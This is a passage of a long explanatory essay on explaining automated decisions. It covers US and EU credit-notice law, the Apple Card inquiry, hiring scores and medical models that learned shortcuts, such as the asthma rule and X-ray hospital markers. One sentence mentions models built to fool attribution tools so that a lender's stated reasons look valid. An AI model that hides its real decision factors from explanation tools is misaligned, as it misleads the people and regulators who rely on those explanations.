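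She discusses several objections herself. Companies make money from secret models, and she sees policy as the only remedy. Readable models take more skill and computing time to build, but she thinks the extra effort is worthwhile when the stakes are high. Some people worry that applicants will game a model they can read. She replies that a well-designed credit score should improve only when a person becomes more creditworthy. Our applicant's scorecard doesn't meet that standard, because her score would rise if she moved a debt to a relative who doesn't report it.

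Other objections are harder to answer. Krishna and colleagues cite research in which complex models were often more accurate, and an experiment in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. Rudin's evidence is also strongest for tables of data. If a bank uses a language model to read an applicant's letters and bank statements, it has no short list of columns from which to build a scorecard.

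Her argument that explanations must be wrong is also too broad. It applies to a second model that imitates the first, but a statement about one decision can be true without reproducing the whole model. "With full points for late payments you would have scored 670" is exactly right, and the bank can confirm it by running the model once.

A readable model solves the problem of faithfulness, because anyone can follow the calculation that produced the outcome, but the calculation alone doesn't fully justify that outcome. A reader can see that Rudin's three rules treat young men differently from young women but still not know whether a court should allow it. The bank's scorecard is readable too, but the bank still has to decide whether to put debt or late payments first in its letter. It could avoid that choice by enclosing the whole table, showing the applicant's points next to the maximum and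 the entries from her file that produced them.

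## What the law requires and what refused people are told

US lenders must give reasons when they refuse someone credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first banned only discrimination by sex or marital status. Two years later Congress extended the ban to race, religion, age and several other grounds, and added the requirement to give reasons. It expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. It also wanted people to learn how to improve their credit and, if the lender had relied on wrong information, to get the mistake corrected. This second aim applies to our applicant, whose file contains a stranger's late payments.

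### What the letter must contain

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, covers the letter, which lawyers call an adverse action notice. A lender must send one after refusing an application, closing an account, making the terms of an account worse or refusing to raise a credit limit. When it refuses a complete application, it must send the letter within 30 days of receiving that application. The letter can either state the lender's reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. An applicant who gets the second kind of letter and doesn't ask may never learn why the lender refused her.

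A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Under the regulation, it can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The bank's answer on the phone, that it lends to nobody under 660, would therefore not be an adequate notice.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for Regulation B since 2011. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons in a lender's notice "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The loan officer's answer about debt doesn't meet this requirement, because the model didn't use debt. A US lender's notice has to name what produced the decision, even if philosophers disagree about whether a justification must do so.

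The same principle applies when a decision involves both a model and an employee. If an applicant fails the scorecard, the reasons must come from the scorecard. If she passes it and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the scorecard also used those facts. If her score falls between passing and failing and an employee refuses her after further review, the reasons must come from both. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

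The lender must name the factors but need not describe how or why they counted against someone. For example, the commentary allows a notice to read "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Our applicant's letter could therefore consist of the words "late payments", with no number, date or indication of how far short she fell. The lender also doesn't have to show that a factor makes sense. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the notice must list it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

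So the notice rule directly enforces only one of the four tests of a justification, that the stated grounds produced the outcome. The ban on discrimination covers whether the grounds are permissible. Nobody has to show the applicant that the grounds were sufficient. If she doubts that the data are true, she has to turn to a different statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that collect and sell information about people.

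Under that act, a lender that relied on a credit report must say so and identify the company that supplied it. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit. According to the commentary, neither disclosure replaces the lender's own reasons, because a credit bureau's score and a bank's decision can be based on different factors. The applicant can then get a free copy of her report and dispute any errors in it. This is probably her best chance of finding the stranger's late payments, but if the notice mentions only her debts, she has little reason to look for them.

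### Two lawful letters about one refusal

Regulation B doesn't fix how many reasons a lender must give or how the lender must choose them. Its commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. For lenders that use a scoring system, it describes two acceptable methods and allows any other that gives substantially similar results. The lender may identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

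Suppose our bank's averages are as follows.

| Feature | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Credit history | 15 | 33 | 20 |
| Late payments | 40 | 45 | 52 |
| Income | 35 | 38 | 33 |

The average score for late payments can be higher among all applicants than among those who just passed, because people who have hardly ever borrowed have had few chances to pay late. Our applicant is below the average for those who just passed by 25 points on debt, 18 on credit history and 5 on late payments. She is below the average for all applicants by 12 points on late payments, 10 on debt and 5 on credit history. A bank that gives two reasons could write "debt and credit history" under the first method, or "late payments and debt" under the second. Both methods are allowed under the commentary, but only the second letter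 mentions late payments, where the entries that aren't hers appear.

It also forbids a lender to leave out any factor that was a principal reason, but which factors are principal depends on the method. A third reason would help her more, because late payments would then appear in either letter.

Most lenders can take these phrases from the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons next to boxes to tick and leave space for others. The list is only illustrative. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", even though the form lists "insufficient credit references". An applicant who read the second phrase might waste time collecting references from shops and landlords.

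### Models that their owners can't explain

With a scorecard, the bank can always work out which factors it scored and by how much each lowered the total. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (Circular 2022-03, May 2022), the CFPB stated that lenders must still give specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The requirement is the same for every technology, so a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving those reasons, and it can't defend a violation by saying that it doesn't understand its own model.

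A footnote addressed the obvious workaround of running an attribution tool and copying its results into the letter. The Bureau observed that such after-the-fact explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. This is close to Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another. It would rightly have put the burden of proof on lenders, who would have needed evidence that their reasons were faithful and could not have assumed so because they had bought a well-known tool. But the Bureau did not describe what would count as validation, which is a serious omission because sound attribution methods can disagree.

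*Adverse action notification requirements* (CFPB Circular 2023-03, 2023) addresses the sample forms. Some lenders were using data from outside the application and the credit file, including data from behavioral tracking. The forms have no box for most of this data, and the Bureau warned lenders against ticking the closest one. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believes that profession matters only because it predicts income. The applicant may earn plenty and would not know that her job had counted.

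The other example concerned existing customers. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason to give her. The lender would likely have to say more about the type of shop, its location or the goods. The Bureau had in mind a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission sued the credit card company CompuCredit, alleging that it reduced customers' credit for behavior that included shopping at pawn shops and nightclubs.

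Both examples involve a proxy, a fact that a model uses because it tends to go along with some other fact. A lender may be tempted to report the fact it cares about, such as income, when the model actually used the proxy. The applicant may then believe this plausible explanation and try to fix something that wasn't the problem.

### What the government has withdrawn and what remains

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that cancelled 67 guidance documents. It gave general reasons for cancelling them all: it now wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so would reduce the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and it thought nobody had much right to rely on nonbinding guidance. It did not argue that the two circulars had misread the law on notices, and it said it might reissue some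 of the documents after a review.

The legal duty to give specific and accurate reasons survived the withdrawal of the circulars, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Much of the circulars' text quoted the regulation and its commentary, and all of the quoted rules on notices still apply. For instance, the regulation's own instructions for the forms forbid ticking the closest box if it is wrong. The withdrawal did remove the Bureau's express statement that complexity is no excuse, along with the footnote about validating explanations. The National Consumer Law Center, which trains and supports consumer lawyers, explains in NCLC (2025) how they can still use the withdrawn documents in court. A judge may well find the reasoning persuasive even though the Bureau no longer endorses it.

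In April 2026 the Bureau amended Regulation B but left section 1002.9 unchanged. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) narrowed the rule against discouraging people from applying, restricted special lending programs for disadvantaged groups, and removed the "effects test". Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group much more than others, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way. The Bureau now holds that the Act prohibits only intentional discrimination, which includes using a neutral factor as a deliberate stand-in for a protected one.

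The change took effect on July 21, 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms that the notice rules have not changed, but argues that the Bureau is contradicting fifty years of consistent interpretation. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in federal court in Washington to have the rule set aside. Borrowers can still bring claims about unequal effects under some state laws and, for home loans, under the Fair Housing Act.

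The amendment didn't change the notices, but it made them more important. People who would rather test systems than explain decisions rely on comparisons between groups, and the effects test gave those comparisons legal force in ordinary lending. Without it, a rejected borrower has to show that the lender meant to discriminate, and her notice is poor evidence of that. A lender might count "length of residence" because it predicts repayment or in order to exclude recent immigrants, and doesn't have to explain which.

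In November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that rent and employment records can introduce unfair lending by proxy, according to *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) from PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments. PYMNTS added that a borrower's rights depend on how the lender got her rental history. If it came in a consumer report, the lender has to name the company that supplied it. A bank could therefore turn down two borrowers for the same missed rent and give them different information about where to dispute it.

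On November 4 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. The title is the administration's current term for all AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists credit decisions among the uses the framework covers. Examiners are to look harder at uses where a failure would have serious consequences, whether or not the technology is sophisticated. That would be a sensible reason to examine loan refusals closely. But the framework adds to banks' existing risk management and sets no new expectations for them. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint by the advocacy group Better Markets that the framework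 ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons.

Some states have gone further than federal law. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on the use of AI in important decisions, including those about loans, jobs, housing and health care. The original version would have entitled anyone who received an unfavorable decision to know the principal reasons for it, how and how much the AI system had contributed, what type of data the system had processed and where the data came from. They could also have corrected wrong data and appealed, to a human if possible. The legislature has since amended the law, and the amended version is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The original version would have helped our applicant more than the federal notice does, because she would have learned the source of the data as well as the reason for the refusal, and had a way to correct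 the data.

### The Apple Card complaints

New York's investigation of the Apple Card gives a rare view of how a regulator handles customers' complaints about an algorithm. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Hansson said customer service staff could only blame the algorithm. The posts spread widely, and the state's Department of Financial Services began to investigate Goldman Sachs Bank, which issued the card and made the credit decisions.

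The Department published its report in March 2021. It had analyzed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no unlawful discrimination against women. It also looked into individual complaints, and the bank could name the factors behind its decisions, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. A lender assesses each applicant's own credit record, but many of the couples had assumed that people who share their finances should get the same terms. A wife who uses her husband's card as an authorized user may have a much thinner record than he does, even if she pays half the bills.

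The report still criticized the bank and Apple for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. That criticism seems right, since Hansson had seen two very different credit limits with no explanation and was reasonably suspicious. The law was of limited help because an applicant approved with a low limit has not been refused, and so generally gets no adverse action notice. Apple later introduced a program that gave some rejected applicants a list of steps, such as paying down debt, and invited them to apply again if they completed the steps.

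This case gives some support to both sides of the argument about testing and explaining. The Department needed statistical analysis to answer the charge of discrimination, and individual files to explain any one person's credit limit. The bank had those files all along, but it gave some explanations only after a public scandal and a state investigation.

### Scores for job applicants

US federal law does not generally require employers to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to employers as well as lenders when they use a consumer report, which can include a background check or other information that an outside company has assembled about a person. Before rejecting an applicant based on such a report, the employer must give him a copy and a description of his rights, so that he can dispute mistakes.

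It is disputed whether this covers the scores that hiring software produces. In January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, whose software ranks candidates for large employers. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants, rates how likely each is to suit the job, and passes the rating to the employer without the applicant seeing it. They argue that this makes the ratings consumer reports, which applicants are entitled to see and correct. Eightfold denies collecting data in the way the suit describes.

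The CFPB supported this reading in a 2024 circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring, but withdrew that circular in May 2025, along with the two on credit. A court can still adopt the reading because it rests on the statute's definition of a consumer report.

If the plaintiffs won, applicants would learn what was in the report, which matters a great deal if it contains someone else's criminal record or lists the wrong employer. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require an employer to state its principal reasons for a rejection the way a lender must. An applicant could learn that he scored two out of five but not what lowered his score, much as Kyle Behm knew only that he had come out "red".

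### Who owes the explanation in Europe

European law relies more on a person's right to ask for information than on a letter. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers argued for years about whether this phrase entitles a person to an explanation of her own case or only to a general description of the system. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have settled much of that question.

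The first concerned SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it a poor assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held about her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its general method for calculating scores. It refused to disclose which information it had used or how it weighted that information, arguing that these were trade secrets. It also argued that the lender made the decision and SCHUFA only supplied the score.

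If that argument had succeeded, nobody might have had to give OQ an explanation. SCHUFA would have owed her none because it hadn't made a decision, and the lender couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself count as an automated decision. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court held that it does if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score leads to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection.

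The ruling makes the credit bureau answerable for its own calculation, which is sensible, since nobody else can explain it. But whether the ruling applies depends on how much weight the lender gives the score. If a bank treats SCHUFA's score as one of twenty inputs, the score may still have caused a particular applicant's refusal, but it would be much harder for her to show that the bank had drawn strongly on it.

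### What a European explanation must contain

The second judgment concerns CK, a customer in Austria. A phone company refused her a mobile contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her a poor credit risk. CK went to the data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic involved. The bureau appealed, claiming trade secrecy, but an Austrian court found that it had neither explained the logic properly nor justified withholding the explanation. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, the City of Vienna refused because it considered that the bureau had already provided enough information. She challenged the refusal, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to be told.

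The Court ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her personal data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and in a form she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. People need an explanation they can follow because the right is meant to let them check that the data about them are correct and, where a decision is automated, express their point of view and contest it.

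The Court then suggested that it might be sufficient to tell a person how far a change in the data taken into account would have led to a different result. This describes a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use the term. For our applicant, the sentence about full points for late payments would be enough. It shows where the error is while revealing little of the scorecard.

However, the suggestion lets the company choose which counterfactual to give, so it could mention only her debt. The Court's broader requirement offers some protection, because a company that described one convenient change might not have explained the procedure it actually applied. National courts will have to decide how many changes a company must describe, and whether these must include changes to things a person can't alter.

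The Court ruled that a company can't defeat a request just by declaring its methods confidential, and that national law may not rule out access to trade secrets as a general matter. A company that believes an answer would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. This also lets a judge or official compare a simple explanation with the secret details behind it, which the applicant could never do, provided somebody involved knows enough about models.

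The European phrase "actually applied" closely resembles the American "actually considered or scored". Both rule out reasons found afterwards, however good. An American lender must send its reasons, or an offer to provide them, without being asked, but can state them in a few words. A European company can wait for a request, but must then give an answer that the person can use to contest the decision.

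Two newer European laws overlap with this right.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated, with legal or similarly serious effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Those based on the output of most high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, with legal or similarly serious effects |
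| Who answers | Whoever controls the data processing | The lender | The organization using the system |
| What a person can ask for | Meaningful information about the logic, and the significance and likely consequences | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, a chance to respond, and a review by a human | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
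| Application date | May 25, 2018 | November 20, 2026 | August 2, 2026, under the Act as adopted in 2024 |

The directive closes a loophole in the GDPR. A bank could once argue that it owed no explanation of the logic because an employee approved each decision, so none was solely automated. Under the directive, the bank owes an explanation if the credit assessment involved automated processing. The directive also puts this duty on the lender, so a borrower doesn't first have to show how strongly the lender relied on another company's score. But her exact rights depend on the national law that implements the directive.

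Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, which include those for selecting job applicants as well as those for assessing creditworthiness. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, but the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation. AI that counts as high-risk because it is part of a medical device generally falls under a different annex, so a patient usually can't rely on Article 86 to find out why such a system suggested a diagnosis.

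Its wording is also less demanding than it first appears. An employer could describe the system's role by saying that it ranked the candidates and that a manager interviewed the top ten, and could list experience and qualifications as the main elements of the decision. Even if all of this were true, the candidate ranked eleventh would still not know what had put her there.

### Notices that name the wrong cause

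Suppose our bank replaces its scorecard with a neural network, which gives a self-employed gardener a lower score because of her profession. The bank runs an attribution tool, which wrongly lists low income as the main factor. The bank then ticks "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and sends the form within 30 days. The form gives a specific reason, in the regulator's own words, about something lenders are allowed to consider. An official reviewing the bank's notices would find nothing wrong with this one. Someone could discover the mistake only by running the gardener's file through the network again with a different profession and the same income.

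The bank in this example is careless, but a dishonest bank could produce the same letter on purpose by using a model built to fool the attribution tool, like the ones Slack and colleagues built.

Lawsuits are unlikely to reveal many such cases. OQ and CK went to court because they knew a company had refused to tell them something. The gardener has a reason that sounds right, so she might try to earn more, but nothing in the letter would make her suspect that the reason was false. Court records therefore contain many disputes about missing explanations but probably greatly understate how often explanations are wrong.

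The Apple Card investigation went further than most because the Department had the bank's data. Its statistical analysis tested whether the bank treated men and women differently. To test the reasons given to refused applicants, an investigator would need a sample of real notices, the files behind them, and the exact version of the model that made each decision. The investigator could then correct or improve the factor named in each notice, rerun the model to see how much the result changed, and do the same for factors the notice left out. A bank could easily do this with its own model, and had good reason to, since under the CFPB's 2022 footnote lenders had to be able to validate their explanations.

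## Medical models that were right for the wrong reasons

Doctors know a great deal about what makes pneumonia dangerous and how it looks on an X-ray, so they can often tell when a model has relied on something irrelevant. Researchers audit medical models by taking one that predicts well, finding out what it relied on, and comparing that with what doctors know about the disease. Loan models are harder to check this way, because no textbook settles whether "length of residence" is a good reason to refuse someone a loan.

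### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still refused to use neural networks on patients, for reasons that Caruana, Lou and colleagues described two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

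Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the team's doctors thought this was probably a real pattern in the data. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send patients with asthma home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

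The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, since they were trained on the same data. The team knew several ways to correct a network's treatment of asthma, but they worried because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a weight that anyone could see and change.

Testing the network on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. Those with asthma had also received intensive care, so the rule predicted their survival correctly. Removing the rule would probably have slightly lowered the network's score on such a test.

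In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a model that was both accurate and readable. It works much like the bank's scorecard, but with curves instead of rows of points:

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting score, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, such as temperature, and fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features that interact, such as age and cancer. The model looks up each of the patient's values on its curve and adds the results. Adding one point to the total more than doubles the odds of death. The model has 46 features and ten pairs, so a doctor could look through all of it in one sitting. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

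The new model had also learned that asthma lowers risk. This time the team could delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients, perhaps again because such patients got earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. The curve for heart rate was also odd, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The hospitals had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

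Suppose the unrepaired model sends home a man with pneumonia and asthma. "Your asthma lowered your risk score" would be a faithful explanation. The man does have asthma, and a doctor may take it into account. The explanation fails to justify the decision only because asthma is no reason to send anyone with pneumonia home. It might be a good reason for a different decision. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) noted that the same model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care, but needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose a treatment.

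This audit worked because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. Caruana and colleagues also found that predicted risk jumped at about age 86, but they couldn't tell whether doctors treat the very old differently or the model had made a mistake. They warn that the model's risk curves show correlations, not causes. Without prior medical knowledge, an audit can identify what a model relied on but not whether it should have.

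### X-rays that gave away the hospital

Auditors have to experiment on a network that reads X-rays, because it has no short list of curves to inspect. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays to train and test neural networks that detect pneumonia. The images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. One neural network, trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai, reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

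About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with about 1 percent at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any images, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network that could recognize the hospital would therefore have an easy way to score well.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9 percent of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It relied heavily on the small metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the tokens would not have helped much, because nearly three quarters of the regions in a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 percent certainty. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward patients from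 its emergency patients without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue. To test that, Zech and colleagues put together training sets with equal numbers of patients from the NIH and Mount Sinai and the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were split between the two. These are three of the five sets:

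| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, new images from the same two places | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network seemed to perform on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but this improvement disappeared on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using which hospital an image came from.

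This problem was even more extreme during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 many researchers announced models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays, often after training them on infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model. Its 408 positive images came from an online collection, gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, and its 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. The model could therefore use any difference between the two sources, even in the lettering on the images, to predict which patients had the disease.

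DeGrave and colleagues report that the model's AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain, a loss of about half its advantage over guessing. They expected a model trained on the Spanish images to do better, because both groups of patients came from the same region, but its AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they tested it on the first set of images.

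These models probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the news site of the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that doctors likely used them rarely or never in the clinic, since they mostly relied on laboratory tests.

### What the highlighted images revealed

DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps to find out what their models had used. These maps are attributions that treat each pixel as a feature, and they highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also highlighted the left and right markers, the corners of the image, the diaphragm, and arrows drawn on the published figures.

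They then checked whether the markers mattered by swapping them between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The model's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. When they swapped random patches of the same size instead, only four out of 1,000 had a larger effect. The infected patient's odds fell from roughly 22,000 to 1 to about 80 to 1. The model still called that image positive, so it must have been using something else in it as well.

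The maps helped suggest what to test, but the swaps provided the proof. A doctor with one patient has only one map, and it may well highlight the lungs. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the Allen School that an AI system might appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems become clear only over many images. Even a suspicious highlight can be ambiguous. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes maps from a Leeds hospital that highlighted diseased areas of the lungs but also breathing tubes and heart monitor wires. The model may have used the tubes as a sign that the patient was very ill, or the tubes may have contributed little.

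Trying a model in a new hospital is a good test, but it misses any shortcut that works everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, even at hospitals that weren't in their training data. If more men than women had COVID-19, a model could use sex as a shortcut in any hospital. In an example from Zech and colleagues that would matter more to patients, a model meant to detect a collapsed lung could instead learn to detect the chest tube that doctors use to treat one. It would do well on X-rays from every hospital but miss people who hadn't been treated yet.

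### Doctors who graded the reasons

Doctors can grade a language model's written reasons separately from its diagnosis. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. They tested GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepted images and that newer models have long since overtaken. They gave it 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked it to describe each image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, reason step by step and choose one of the listed answers.

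GPT-4V chose correctly 81.6 percent of the time. Physicians scored 77.8 percent without reference materials, which was not significantly different from the model's score, and 95.2 percent with them. Nine physicians then graded the model's reasons and found at least one flaw in 35.5 percent of the cases it had answered correctly. Its image descriptions were wrong most often, in 27.2 percent of its correct answers, compared with 12.4 percent for its reasoning and 8.9 percent for its medical knowledge. In one case it correctly diagnosed syphilis but did not identify that two pictures showed the same kind of sore from different angles.

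These grades are somewhat uncertain. One physician graded each case, and when Jin and colleagues had a second physician grade 34 of them, the two agreed only moderately about the image descriptions. The graders could also see the official answer and explanation, and nobody graded the reasons that physicians would have given. But the physicians who did best on the quizzes tended to find the most flaws, which suggests that the weaker ones overlooked some.

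GPT-4V described many of the images wrongly and still diagnosed the patients correctly, possibly because it did not need the images. *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* tested the model on a different set of questions, and it answered 78 percent of the clinical ones correctly from the text alone. Adding the images did not help. If the same is true of the quizzes, some of GPT-4V's image descriptions had no effect on its answers, including some that the physicians had marked as correct.

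Later models do much better. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of emergency cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians, in a 2026 *Science* study by Peter Brodeur and colleagues. An earlier version of the study, posted in December 2024, also included grades for written reasoning, on a ten-point scale designed for doctors' notes. A preview version of the model, o1, received full marks for 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for experienced physicians.

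This is strong evidence that a language model can write an excellent case for a diagnosis. The scale gives points for a clear summary of the patient, a sensible list of possible diseases and good arguments for and against them. A model could do all of that after reaching its answer in some other way. Another 2026 study, by Rao and colleagues, found that models tended to settle on one disease too early when several were possible, according to M3 Global Research, a medical market-research company.

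### Strong results without a test of the reasons

Some of the best evidence so far about diagnoses comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and debate what is wrong. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) explains that the patient is simulated by another language model, which holds the case file and reveals a fact only when asked for it.

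The company published new results in *Science* in October 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO was right on 83 percent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with them. On records from US emergency departments, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. The physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally refer cases as hard as the journal's to specialists.

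Those differences are large, but the results measure diagnostic accuracy and the estimated cost of tests. They don't include grades for the panel's reasons or a test of whether those reasons produced the diagnosis. The debate must have some effect, since the agents use it to decide which tests to order. In the 2025 version of the work, organizing a language model into a panel raised its accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. That shows the panel as a whole helps, but not which of its arguments decided a particular case.

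The study also didn't establish whether patients would be better off, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft is now working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study the system with real patients.

### Whether medicine needs the reasons

If that study goes well, should anyone care how MAI-DxO reaches its diagnoses? In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an influential argument for putting accuracy first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They were right to use both drugs because they worked. Medical theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong, so London trusts careful testing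 more than a convincing explanation. He wants regulators to make sure that a system is accurate and reliable for its specific intended use, and thinks that preferring a less accurate model because people can understand it may lead to deaths.

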